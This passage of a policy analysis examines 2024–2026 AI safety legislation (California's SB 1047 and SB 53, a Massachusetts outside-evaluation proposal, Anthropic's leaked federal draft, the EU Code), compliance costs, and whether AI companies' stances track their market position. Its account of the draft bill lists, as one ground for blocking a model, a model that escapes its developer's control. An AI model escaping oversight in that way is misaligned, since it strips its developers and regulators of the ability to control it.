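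3. The evaluator sees the unredacted documents and the most capable models, and may question the developer. The developer may restrict note-taking or require the evaluator to work on its premises.
4. The evaluator assesses each type of catastrophic risk and the models' ability to automate AI research. It also says whether it disagrees with the developer's own conclusions.
5. Within 30 days of giving the developer its findings, the evaluator publishes them, with limited redactions.

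A separate annual audit would check compliance, much as in Illinois. The auditor would check whether a company kept its promises, whereas an evaluator could find the promises themselves inadequate. The state could not halt development because of a bad evaluation, so any pressure on the company would come from publicity.

Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country" (quoted in Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

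OpenAI wrote to the legislators negotiating the bill on 18 and 19 August and asked them to copy Illinois. Donnie Fowler, its head of state policy, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection that checks the brake lights and wipers. He told Ryan that the Massachusetts evaluation would be like taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months. OpenAI also warned that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people from the risks the legislators feared.

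The comparison is fair about the amount of work, but taking the engine apart may be reasonable to find out whether it could explode. The warning about delays is weaker, because the amendment sets a schedule for evaluations but does not make a release wait for one. Evaluations could still slow a release if they needed the same engineers, but OpenAI would have to show how much of the engineers' time evaluations would take.

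Google objected that no standards for such tests exist yet, so companies could not be sure of the results or of whether they had complied, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). Meta had said much the same about SB 1047. The text of the Massachusetts bill gives Google's complaint some support. Evaluations could begin on 1 January 2027, but the attorney general, who would have to publish standards for evaluators' qualifications, would have a year from the law's effective date to prepare the plan that includes them.

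Anthropic's support for this proposal is stronger evidence than its endorsement of SB 53. Its largest rivals opposed the Massachusetts provisions, and nobody knew whether the provisions would pass. They would have required more of Anthropic than any existing state law, and an evaluator could have embarrassed Anthropic as easily as OpenAI. Anthropic's position was not a surprise, though, because the provisions resembled the framework it had published in June.

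OpenAI later softened its position but did not accept the disputed part. Lehane wrote in September that the company supported "independent audits" in the Massachusetts legislation, which covers the annual compliance check. He still preferred that the federal government handle technical assessments of models.

The proposal was still undecided in early December. The House had passed its version of the economic development bill 148 to 2 with no provisions on frontier AI, and negotiators from both chambers had been working on a compromise since 30 July. The bill dies if they do not agree by the end of the session on 5 January 2027, according to Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*.

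### OpenAI asks for mandatory federal rules

On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements and urged Congress to pass them before it adjourned in December. It also endorsed four California bills that had already passed the legislature. SB 813 creates a process for designating independent organizations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 sets standards for AI auditors. The other two deal with children's use of companion chatbots and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

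The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reported that Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 the same day. OpenAI therefore risked little by endorsing them, since it could no longer influence the text and the governor was about to approve it. The announcement's request to Congress was more important. OpenAI wanted rules for "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier, with no burden on startups and no special restrictions on open weights. It also said that governments should set shared standards for when development should slow or stop.

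*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were considering a draft that went further than disclosure. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. A duty to take reasonable care had been central to SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed, arguing that the issue should be left to the federal government. Lehane now wrote that OpenAI expected to support federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", even if it was not what the company would have designed. He did not commit OpenAI to any particular bill.

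### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been sharing with congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said lawmakers had asked to see how Anthropic's June framework might look as legislation. The draft can therefore be compared with that framework and with the FRONTIER Act. The table draws on Hashim (2026), *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, and Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

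| Subject | Anthropic's June framework | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | A system rates evaluators and assigns them to developers | Evaluators must meet standards and licensing requirements | Evaluators register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Blocking a model | The government has authority to block dangerous deployments | Easier than under Anthropic's draft, in Hashim's view | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court |
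| Preemption | Narrow, and only if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Displaces state frontier safety laws but not child safety laws | Similar, but also stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

The draft allows a model to be blocked only if it poses a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than a billion dollars of damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The Commerce Department has to make its own case in court, separate from any evaluator's findings, and the judge owes no deference to the department or the evaluator. An evaluator that discovers an imminent risk must tell the department within 72 hours.

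Hashim thought Anthropic's draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways. It has good provisions on companies' security, and it addresses both failures of containment and the automation of AI research. But he still thought the draft was much weaker than the Act overall.

### The critics and Anthropic's reply

Bullock, who had criticized the Great American AI Act for its preemption, objected to how Anthropic's draft treated evaluators. He argued that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Anthropic itself had made the point in June, when it proposed the system for assigning evaluators, that a developer that can choose its evaluator has a reason to choose a lenient one.

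Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry". It would require the court to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. He also thought the draft would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model, because it would take that power from the states and give the federal government only a narrow version of it.

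Others objected that the draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe, so only Congress could strengthen the law once it had displaced state laws. Anthropic has often said that AI is advancing too quickly for slow lawmaking, which makes this part of the draft particularly hard to defend.

By Stanciuc's account, Anthropic's draft federal bill would have displaced state laws on public disclosure, incident reporting and third-party evaluation. Those are the subjects of SB 53 and SB 315, which Anthropic had endorsed, and of the Massachusetts proposal, which it was still supporting. As Anthropic had said in June, it would have been reasonable to trade these laws for a stronger federal one. But the draft was weaker than the Massachusetts proposal on evaluators, because it set no standards for their qualifications, while the Massachusetts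 text directs the attorney general to do so.

Cimino answered the critics over the following days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his statement with objections to each part. Cimino said that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to make clearer that states kept an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He added that some members of Congress had deep reservations about passing a law that did not constrain regulation at either the state or the federal level.

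He conceded less on the power to block a model. He argued that the law should guard this substantial power against abuse, but not set the bar so high that the government could never use it. He compared the procedure to those for urgent workplace and chemical dangers. Mowshowitz replied that those are ordinary dangers, where a court can weigh harms against benefits, while a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. Mowshowitz wanted the government to be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards.

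Cimino said that the thresholds for harm came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. Safety advocates had accepted similar thresholds in SB 53, where they determine what a company must disclose and report. Anthropic's draft instead uses them to determine when the government may act, and a threshold that is acceptable for disclosure may be much too high for an emergency power. For example, the Hugging Face break-in was serious enough for OpenAI to ask for a new law, but on its own it would probably not have justified an order under the draft.

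### Anthropic's conflict with the Trump administration

Hashim suggests that Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself from a "capricious executive branch". Anthropic had good reason to be wary, because in June 2026 it was in a standoff with the Commerce Department, which had suspended two of its models under export controls. According to The Framework (2026), a newsletter and podcast on AI law, the department restored access to Mythos 5 for selected operators of critical infrastructure on 26 June but kept the consumer model, Fable 5, fully suspended. Even Mowshowitz, who wants the government to have a stronger blocking power, called its use of the existing one terrible and ad hoc.

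This history could explain why Anthropic wanted a judge to decide each case, and why the draft bars other agencies and officials from suspending a model. But Cimino said the bill would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. If he is right, the draft would give Anthropic little protection from another order like the one that had hurt it.

Anthropic's earlier position explains the draft at least as well as this conflict does. In July 2024, Anthropic asked California to let the state act before a catastrophe only in narrow cases, such as an imminent danger. The draft applies the same preference to the federal government. But in 2024 Anthropic also supported liability for a developer whose poor safety plan contributed to a disaster. The 2026 draft leaves liability to the states' existing common law, Cimino said, so it preserves some of that deterrent and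 adds little to it.

The lack of a licensing or assignment system for evaluators is the best evidence in the draft that Anthropic, too, will ask for softer rules when it writes them itself. Distrust of the administration doesn't explain the omission, because such a system need not give any official the power to suspend a model. The need for votes in Congress doesn't explain it either, because the FRONTIER Act showed that a Republican and a Democrat could agree on licensing.

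## What the rules cost and which developers they cover

Under the barrier version of the capture account, a leading company gains from a rule only if the business it wins from burdened rivals is worth more than its own added compliance costs. Whether these rules could benefit a leading company in this way depends on which rivals they cover and how much those rivals must spend to comply.

### Thresholds and penalties

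Some accounts of SB 53 describe earlier drafts. *SB 53 FAQs*, for example, gives a revenue threshold of $100 million and fines of up to $10 million. The legislature later raised the threshold to $500 million and cut the maximum fine to $1 million, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded. The table uses the final texts.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | The Code and the AI Act |
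|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Safety duties presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP; other duties for every general-purpose model |
| Training cost | More than $100 million | No threshold | No threshold |
| Company revenue | No threshold | Most duties apply only above $500 million, counting affiliates | No threshold |
| Relief for small companies | None beyond the cost threshold | A short transparency report, no framework and no civil penalty | Help from the AI Office |
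| Another company modifies the model | Covered if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a cost above $10 million | Covered if it used more than 10²⁶ FLOP itself | It becomes a provider if it used more than a third of the original's compute |
| Open-weight models | Covered, with some responsibility for altered copies | Covered like closed models | Free and open-source models are exempt from documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk |
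| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeat violations, plus damages | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 1047's cost threshold would have exempted some models above its compute threshold. *SB 53 FAQs* cites an estimate that a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $70 million in mid-2024. At that price, the bill would have applied only to models trained with at least roughly 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. SB 53 has no cost threshold, so companies with smaller budgets will cross its compute threshold as computing gets cheaper. Its revenue threshold protects those companies instead.

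SB 53's civil penalties also apply only to developers above the revenue threshold. A smaller frontier developer faces no civil penalty for failing to meet its lighter duties, although its employees can still sue over retaliation for whistleblowing.

The European maximum could be much harder on small companies. It stays at €15 million for companies with turnover below €500 million, the level at which 3% of turnover equals €15 million. A company with turnover of €50 million could in principle owe 30% of it. The Commission doesn't have to impose the maximum, but a small company's investors would have to consider it. In California, the $1 million maximum is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the threshold and a smaller share for larger companies.

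### Companies above and below the lines

Only a few models exceeded SB 53's compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. But it also states that no existing model comes near the threshold, which conflicts with Carnegie's account and, if true, would mean the law covers almost no developers.

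The evidence that SB 53 covers a developer is strongest for OpenAI and xAI, which *SB 53 FAQs* identified in 2025 as the only developers publicly known to have crossed the compute threshold. xAI is now part of SpaceX, so SpaceX's revenue counts toward the $500 million revenue threshold, regardless of how much Grok earns. Anthropic has published a framework to comply with SB 53, so it evidently considers itself covered.

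SB 1047 would probably have covered much the same companies in 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the cost of a training program for this year's frontier models at hundreds of millions of dollars. That figure includes more than computing power, but a company spending that much would probably exceed the bill's $100 million threshold.

The EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is a tenth of California's and covers more models. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model exceeded the EU threshold but not California's. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission estimated that reaching 10²⁵ FLOP cost tens of millions of euros and said that only a handful of companies developed such models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites a later count of 30 models at or above that threshold. Startups that build products on other companies' models generally fall below all of these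 thresholds unless they do very large training runs of their own.

Companies seldom disclose their training compute, and private companies rarely publish full accounts, so outsiders cannot reliably predict which developer will next cross both of SB 53's thresholds. How much a developer's duties change at that point depends on which threshold it crosses last. Meta already had far more than $500 million in revenue when its models were below 10²⁶ FLOP, so a single larger training run would make it subject to all of the law's duties at once.

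A startup would more likely cross the compute threshold first and face only the lighter duties. Because the revenue test uses the previous calendar year, a company growing as fast as Anthropic did in 2025 could keep the lighter duties until the following January if it had earned less than $500 million the year before.

### Estimates of compliance cost

The published estimates concern related rules instead of SB 53 or the final Code. The most detailed is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which calculated the cost of the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models, the strictest version then under negotiation. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, its estimate has three parts:

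- €644,000 for internal evaluations, based on five extra staff working for just over five months at San Francisco salaries;
- €410,000 for external evaluations, based on expert opinion and the cost of similar checks in other regulated industries;
- €360,000 for documentation and quality management, based largely on the Commission's 2021 impact assessment.

Together these come to about €1.4 million per model. The Future Society calculated that compliance would add 0.07% to the investment needed for a model of this size and 1.34% for one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. The percentage is higher for smaller models because much of the work costs the same whatever the model's size.

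The 0.07% figure understates the relative cost of compliance for some companies. The Future Society compared the cost with an investment of almost €2 billion, which includes buying the chips and other hardware. A company that rented its computing power at the mid-2024 price would spend about $70 million on the training run, and compliance would add about 2%. The Future Society also had a reason to prefer a low estimate, since it used the figure to argue for stricter rules. It later supported SB 1047, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024).

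*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a much higher percentage, an estimate that complying with the AI Act could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total cost. It also cites an estimate that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some types of system. The 17% estimate dates from 2021, before the Act had any rules for general-purpose models, and both estimates concern AI systems more broadly. A €400,000 bill could ruin a small product but would barely affect a frontier model's budget. The paper argues for automating compliance, and high costs strengthen that argument.

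The closest American estimate is for a federal rule, proposed under President Biden's executive order, that would have required developers of advanced models to report to the Commerce Department every quarter. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, reports that the department expected the work to take 5,000 hours a year across up to 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. That comes to about $33,500 per company at the hourly rate for lawyers in a California impact study he also cites.

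Three industry groups told the department that its estimate was much too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the first year's work, and got figures from 280 to 1,140 hours. A chatbot's guess is poor evidence of what a company would spend, and Rinehart offers the results only as a rough check. He has better evidence that official estimates are unreliable, because federal auditors found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

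The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 is less useful for estimating developers' costs because it covers costs to the state, such as the cost of enforcing the whistleblower rules.

These estimates mostly cover staff time and testing, and none includes the cost of delaying a release. SB 53 never requires a company to hold back a model, but SB 1047 and the Code both could. Delay would probably hurt a company with one important model more than a company with several already on sale.

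### Cost as a share of revenue

The Future Society's estimate of €1.4 million was worth about $1.5 million at the time. The table applies that estimate to a large laboratory with $7 billion in revenue (Anthropic's annualized figure in October 2025) and to a developer just above SB 53's threshold. Because the estimate is old and uncertain, the last row multiplies it by ten.

| | Large laboratory | Developer just above the threshold |
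|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $7 billion | $500 million |
| One model a year ($1.5 million) | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| Four models a year ($6 million) | 0.09% | 1.2% |
| Four models at ten times the cost ($60 million) | 0.9% | 12% |

The smaller developer pays fourteen times as much relative to revenue. The rules therefore burden smaller companies more, as the barrier version requires, but a cost of 1.2% of revenue is unlikely to drive out a company that can afford frontier training runs, though a cost of 12% might.

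The original figure is probably too high for SB 53, because the law doesn't require external evaluation. Without that evaluation, the cost falls to about $1.1 million per model, or 0.2% of the smaller developer's revenue. The original figure is probably too low for the Code, because signatories must keep assessing a model after release and update their reports. The Code is therefore more likely than SB 53 to put a smaller developer at a serious disadvantage.

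The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is slightly less than the estimated cost of complying for one model. A company that ignored the law could face several penalties and a public lawsuit, but the fine alone gives it little reason to comply.

### New costs and existing costs

The Future Society tried to count only spending beyond a company's existing safety work, and assumed that every affected company already had staff who tested its models for dangerous behavior. Its estimate therefore fits established laboratories better than newcomers.

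OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI already had safety frameworks, so their new costs under SB 53 come mainly from confidential summaries for the state, the anonymous channel for employees, and incident reporting. Anthropic still wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the law.

A newcomer would also have to hire people to do the underlying work. Ten researchers at the highest salary in The Future Society's estimate would cost about $4.6 million a year, or 0.9% of revenue for a company just above the threshold. That is more than the estimated cost of compliance for three new models.

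The leading developers have little to gain from SB 53, because their largest rivals already meet most of its requirements and newcomers are exempt from most of them until they have $500 million in revenue.

Some costs may change quickly. New York's RAISE Act makes large developers pay a share of the regulator's budget, which California does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Automation could lower other costs. The Institute for Law & AI's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that AI systems will run evaluations, compile transparency reports and monitor for incidents. If small developers could buy such tools cheaply, having few compliance staff would be less of a disadvantage.

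### Effects on startups

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added SB 53's revenue threshold "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, describes the law's scope as clear and narrow but says the definition of a frontier model could be better. Critics argue that the exemption may not last, that it could discourage companies from growing, and that startups may still pay for regulation through their suppliers.

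California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to SB 53's definitions by January 2027 and every year after. It cannot change them itself, and its recommendations must reserve the full duties for "well-resourced" developers. But the legislature can pass a stricter law, and it wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day require one. Ziosi and her colleagues list the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions California faces in implementing the law.

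Technical progress may add to the pressure to lower the threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warned that better algorithms could make compute thresholds outdated very quickly, and advised against using compute alone. If a model trained with much less than 10²⁶ FLOP became dangerous, lawmakers would have a good safety reason to lower the threshold, which would then cover more small companies. The trade association Chamber of Progress objects that compute thresholds can catch harmless models and miss dangerous smaller ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law*.

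Anthropic's June 2026 framework proposed a lower compute threshold than SB 53's. According to Digital Applied (2026), a business blog, it would require testing of models above 10²⁵ FLOP if the developer had $500 million in AI revenue or spent $1 billion on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a heavily funded rival with few sales, which SB 53 largely exempts. This gives some support to the argument that the rules Anthropic favors would keep out competitors. But a company that spends $1 billion on research is not a typical startup, and $6 million a year for compliance would be 0.6% of that budget.

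A startup might try to stay below a threshold to avoid the duties that apply above it. Suppose crossing $500 million in revenue costs a company $6 million a year for four models and $4.6 million for ten new researchers. If it keeps 40% of its added revenue as profit, it needs another $26.5 million in sales to cover this, or about 5% growth. A less profitable company would need more, but few companies growing as fast as the AI industry would turn away customers for this reason.

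A small developer that could train a useful model just below 10²⁵ FLOP would have a stronger incentive to stop there in Europe, because the safety duties begin at that threshold whatever the company's revenue. A developer must estimate its compute before a large training run and tell the Commission if it expects to cross the threshold, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. It may argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides.

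A startup would also lose its exemption in California if it sold a controlling stake to a company whose revenue took the combined total above $500 million. The law counts affiliates' revenue and defines an affiliate by control, so a minority investor with no control should not count. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* nevertheless warns that affiliates might include major investors.

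Startups that never train a frontier model might still pay more to use one, but the increase would be tiny if the estimates are roughly right. If the large laboratory in the table passed on the full $6 million to customers in proportion to their spending, a startup that spent $1 million a year with it would pay about $860 more. Even if the cost were ten times as high, the increase would be under 1%.

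Startups would lose far more if regulation discouraged developers from releasing open-weight models, which Andreessen Horowitz warned SB 1047 would do. SB 53 mostly avoids this problem because it does not hold developers responsible for altered copies of their models. The Code is more likely to discourage releases, since a company must not release a powerful open-weight model that it cannot make acceptably safe.

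## Do the positions follow market position?

When OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about SB 1047 in August 2024, OpenAI had roughly nine times Anthropic's revenue. By autumn 2026, Anthropic had more revenue than OpenAI. If companies back rules to burden their rivals, a reversal this large should have changed what both wanted from lawmakers. The other companies are harder to rank because Google and Meta are rich mainly from advertising, and xAI has built highly rated models that few businesses buy.

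### Market position at four dates

AI companies usually report a run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. It can be well above what a fast-growing company has booked. Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* gives Anthropic a run rate of $5 billion by July 2025. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company booked $787 million in the quarter that ended in June 2025, or about $3.1 billion at an annual rate.

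Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from $87 million in January 2024 to $1 billion in December, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. If it grew at a steady rate, it was about $400 million in August, which fits the $386 million in revenue that Anthropic's filing gives for the whole year. The same method puts OpenAI's run rate in August at about $3.5 billion, using the figures for the start of 2024 and 2025 in You and Bye (2026), *An update on AI’s most important number*.

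OpenAI's annualized revenue reached $13 billion in August 2025. Anthropic's was between $5 billion and $7 billion when it endorsed SB 53 that September. xAI was much smaller, at about $500 million in 2025, according to a Voronoi infographic that reuses Epoch AI's estimates.

Anthropic passed OpenAI in revenue in the second quarter of 2026, with $11.6 billion to OpenAI's $6.7 billion. In the third quarter, Anthropic took in $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Anthropic kept its lead, although Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that its growth slowed and it returned to an operating loss. Its run-rate revenue was $81 billion as of October 31, 2026, according to a company filing cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue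 as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

Sources disagree about OpenAI's run rate, but Anthropic's was higher on either figure. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in late September that OpenAI's was close to $70 billion, citing people familiar with the company's finances. OpenAI told investors that it had ended September at about $50 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reported that the rate was unchanged at the end of November and that quarterly performance was almost 20% below the company's own projections.

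The two companies also count some sales differently. When a customer buys through a cloud provider, Anthropic books the full price and OpenAI books only its share, as You and Bye explain. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). To bring Anthropic's third-quarter revenue down to OpenAI's, those providers would have to keep about four-fifths of the money from the sales they handle. The accounting difference exaggerates Anthropic's lead, but Anthropic would probably still be ahead if both companies counted sales the same way.

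Google and Meta do not report their revenue from AI models separately. In 2024, total revenue was about $350 billion for Google's parent company and $165 billion for Meta. Total revenue shows what they could afford but is a poor measure of their standing in AI.

The best figures on business customers come from Menlo Ventures (2025), which invests in Anthropic and so has a stake in the result. In the summer of 2025, it asked 150 technical decision-makers how they divided their AI work among models. Anthropic had 32% of the work, OpenAI 25%, Google 20% and Meta 9%. OpenAI's share had been half at the end of 2023. The survey measured use, not spending, and gave no figure for xAI.

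The companies rank differently on model quality. In August 2024, OpenAI led Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers, and xAI's Grok-2 soon tied with Google for second place. In July 2025, the independent tester Artificial Analysis put xAI's Grok 4 first with 73 points, ahead of OpenAI and Google with 70 each and Anthropic with 64. OpenAI took the lead the following month with GPT-5. Meta had fallen behind by then, since businesses had found its Llama 4 models, released that April, disappointing in practice.

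Meta was among the leaders by number of users. It said in May 2025 that its assistant had a billion monthly users, while OpenAI said in August that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. Meta had put its assistant inside apps that people already used, so its total is a poor measure of how many people chose the assistant.

The table sets the companies' run rates, where estimates exist, beside their positions.

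| Company | August 2024: SB 1047 | July 2025: the Code | September 2025: SB 53 | Autumn 2026: later proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About $3.5 billion; opposed | About $13 billion; signed all three chapters | About $13 billion; no formal position, but sought an exemption | About $50 billion; wants mandatory federal rules, opposed Massachusetts's outside evaluations |
| Anthropic | About $0.4 billion; thought the amended bill probably worthwhile | $5 billion; signed all three chapters | $5–7 billion; endorsed | About $81 billion; backed Massachusetts's evaluations, but drafted a weaker federal bill |
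| Google | Opposed | Signed all three chapters, with reservations | No formal position | Opposed Massachusetts's evaluations |
| Meta | Opposed | Refused | No formal position; called the law "a positive step" | Rejects government review before release |
| xAI | Musk supported | About $0.5 billion; signed the safety chapter only | No formal position | Part of SpaceX; fighting California's training-data law in court |

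### Do leaders support the rules and followers oppose them?

The barrier version of the capture account does not fit most of the companies' positions on SB 1047. OpenAI opposed the bill, even though it had the most revenue from AI models and already had a safety framework, so it could have met the requirements more easily than most rivals. Anthropic, a much smaller challenger, told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill even though xAI had started late and would have had to write a safety framework from scratch.

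A defender of the barrier version could reply that OpenAI had more to lose. An audit costs about the same for any developer, but liability can grow with the number of people who use a model, and ChatGPT had far more users than Claude. OpenAI might have opposed SB 1047 because its added costs exceeded anything it could gain from rivals. This is a reasonable account of OpenAI's interests, but a defender who relies on it gives up the claim that market leaders support safety rules because they can bear them more easily.

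Musk's support is just as hard to explain by market position. A law that slowed every large developer equally would have kept xAI behind its rivals. He might have hoped that it would slow OpenAI more, and he had filed a new lawsuit against OpenAI earlier that month. But personal hostility to a rival is a different motive from protecting a strong market position.

The Code fits the prediction much better. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three companies with the largest shares of business use in Menlo's survey, signed every chapter. Meta, which had the smallest share of the four, refused. But signing a voluntary code puts little burden on other companies. The AI Act bound Meta whether or not OpenAI signed. A signatory could raise a rival's costs only indirectly, by helping to make the Code the standard the Commission used to judge other companies.

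Meta's refusal is also a poor example of a weak company avoiding an expense. Even multiplied by ten and applied to four models a year, The Future Society's estimate of compliance costs came to $60 million, less than 0.04% of Meta's 2024 revenue. Meta was even willing to lose money on its models. PitchBook (2026), a private-investment research firm, judged that Meta priced Muse Spark near or below cost, which only a company funded by advertising could afford. Delay might have worried Meta more than compliance costs. Two-thirds of the builders Menlo surveyed had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider in the past year, while only 11% had changed providers. Performance also mattered to them more than price. A company trying to catch up therefore has reason to fear any rule that could delay its next release.

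SB 53 can't show whether companies' positions follow their market position, because only Anthropic took a formal position on the bill. Measured by revenue, Anthropic was a challenger endorsing a rule that would bind the leader, but by Menlo's figures it was the leader itself.

The next table shows how the results for SB 1047 and the Code change with the measure of market position. A full signature counts as support for the Code. The table leaves out xAI's partial signature, which fits neither prediction cleanly, and companies with no usable figure for a given measure.

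| Measure | Leaders in 2024 | Companies that contradict the prediction on SB 1047 | Leaders in July 2025 | Companies that contradict it on the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from AI models | OpenAI | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI | OpenAI, Anthropic | None |
| Share of business use | OpenAI | OpenAI, Anthropic | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | None |
| Model rankings | OpenAI, Google, xAI | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | xAI, OpenAI, Google | Anthropic |
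| Number of users | OpenAI, Meta | OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, xAI | OpenAI, Meta, Google | Meta, Anthropic |
| Total company revenue | Google, Meta | Google, Meta, Anthropic, xAI | Google, Meta | Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic |

When market position is measured by business use, the prediction fits the companies' responses to the Code perfectly. But it doesn't fit their responses to SB 1047 under any measure, and SB 1047 is the better test because it would have burdened rivals directly.

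By autumn 2026 the companies' positions seemed to fit the barrier version better. Anthropic had the most revenue and supported the strictest evaluation rules. Meta, which had been catching up, wanted the least oversight. Pielemeier and colleagues found that Zuckerberg rejected government review before release, arguing that the United States could lose its lead if a release were delayed by even a month, and that he did not mention external audits. OpenAI and Google were in between. OpenAI wanted the government to build up CAISI as its central testing body, but did not say whether CAISI should be able to stop a release. Google proposed that developers certify their own models to a body funded by industry and supervised by government.

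However, the prediction does not hold as a general rule for these five companies. OpenAI and Google were two of the strongest companies in the industry, and both opposed the Massachusetts evaluations. Anthropic was more favorable than OpenAI, Google and Meta in 2024, when it was still a small company.

### Do supporters resist exemptions for small companies?

The developers' positions did not follow their market position. In 2024, Anthropic asked that California be able to raise SB 1047's compute threshold, and it then suggested a revenue threshold for SB 53 before the legislature adopted one. OpenAI's later proposals for federal law also spared startups. By contrast, a coalition of trade associations critical of SB 53 asked lawmakers to cover dangerous models regardless of the developer's size.

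The exemptions cost Anthropic very little, however. The threshold it first suggested was $100 million in annual revenue, about 2% of its own run rate at the time, so it would have gained little even if a company that size had closed and Anthropic had won all its customers. You and Bye estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the frontier model market, and that every other company devoted to developing models, including xAI before SpaceX bought it, had a run rate below $1 billion.

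The prediction therefore fails, and so does the common accusation that Anthropic backs regulation to crush startups. Exempting startups would not stop a company from using regulation to burden Google, Meta or xAI, but SB 53 offered little chance to burden them because all three already had safety frameworks.

### Do companies favor rules that match what they already do?

The positions often follow market position. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because the law would formalize its existing practice. OpenAI said the Code was compatible with its existing safety work, and it asked California to require monitoring during training after expanding its own monitoring. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Google's 2026 proposal would have auditors check at first whether a company had followed its stated process. This suits any company that already has such a process.

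But this tendency explains the details of what companies ask for better than it explains whether they support a rule. OpenAI and Anthropic both had safety frameworks in August 2024, but they disagreed about a bill that would have made such frameworks compulsory. Musk supported the same bill when xAI had no framework. xAI later signed the most demanding chapter of the Code and refused the two lighter ones. Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts evaluations is another exception, because those evaluations would have required more than any existing state law.

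The prediction partly holds, but that does little to distinguish regulatory capture from sincere belief, since either could lead a company to back rules it already follows.

### Do stances change when ranks change?

Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026, which makes that quarter the clearest test of whether positions follow market position. If they do, Anthropic should have become friendlier to rules that burden rivals, and OpenAI more hostile.

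Anthropic did ask for more that June, when it proposed letting the government block dangerous models. In 2024, it had wanted the state to act before a catastrophe only in narrow cases. In September, Amodei called for "pacing" frontier development, and a general slowdown can help whichever company is ahead. Taken alone, Anthropic's record from June to September fits the prediction.

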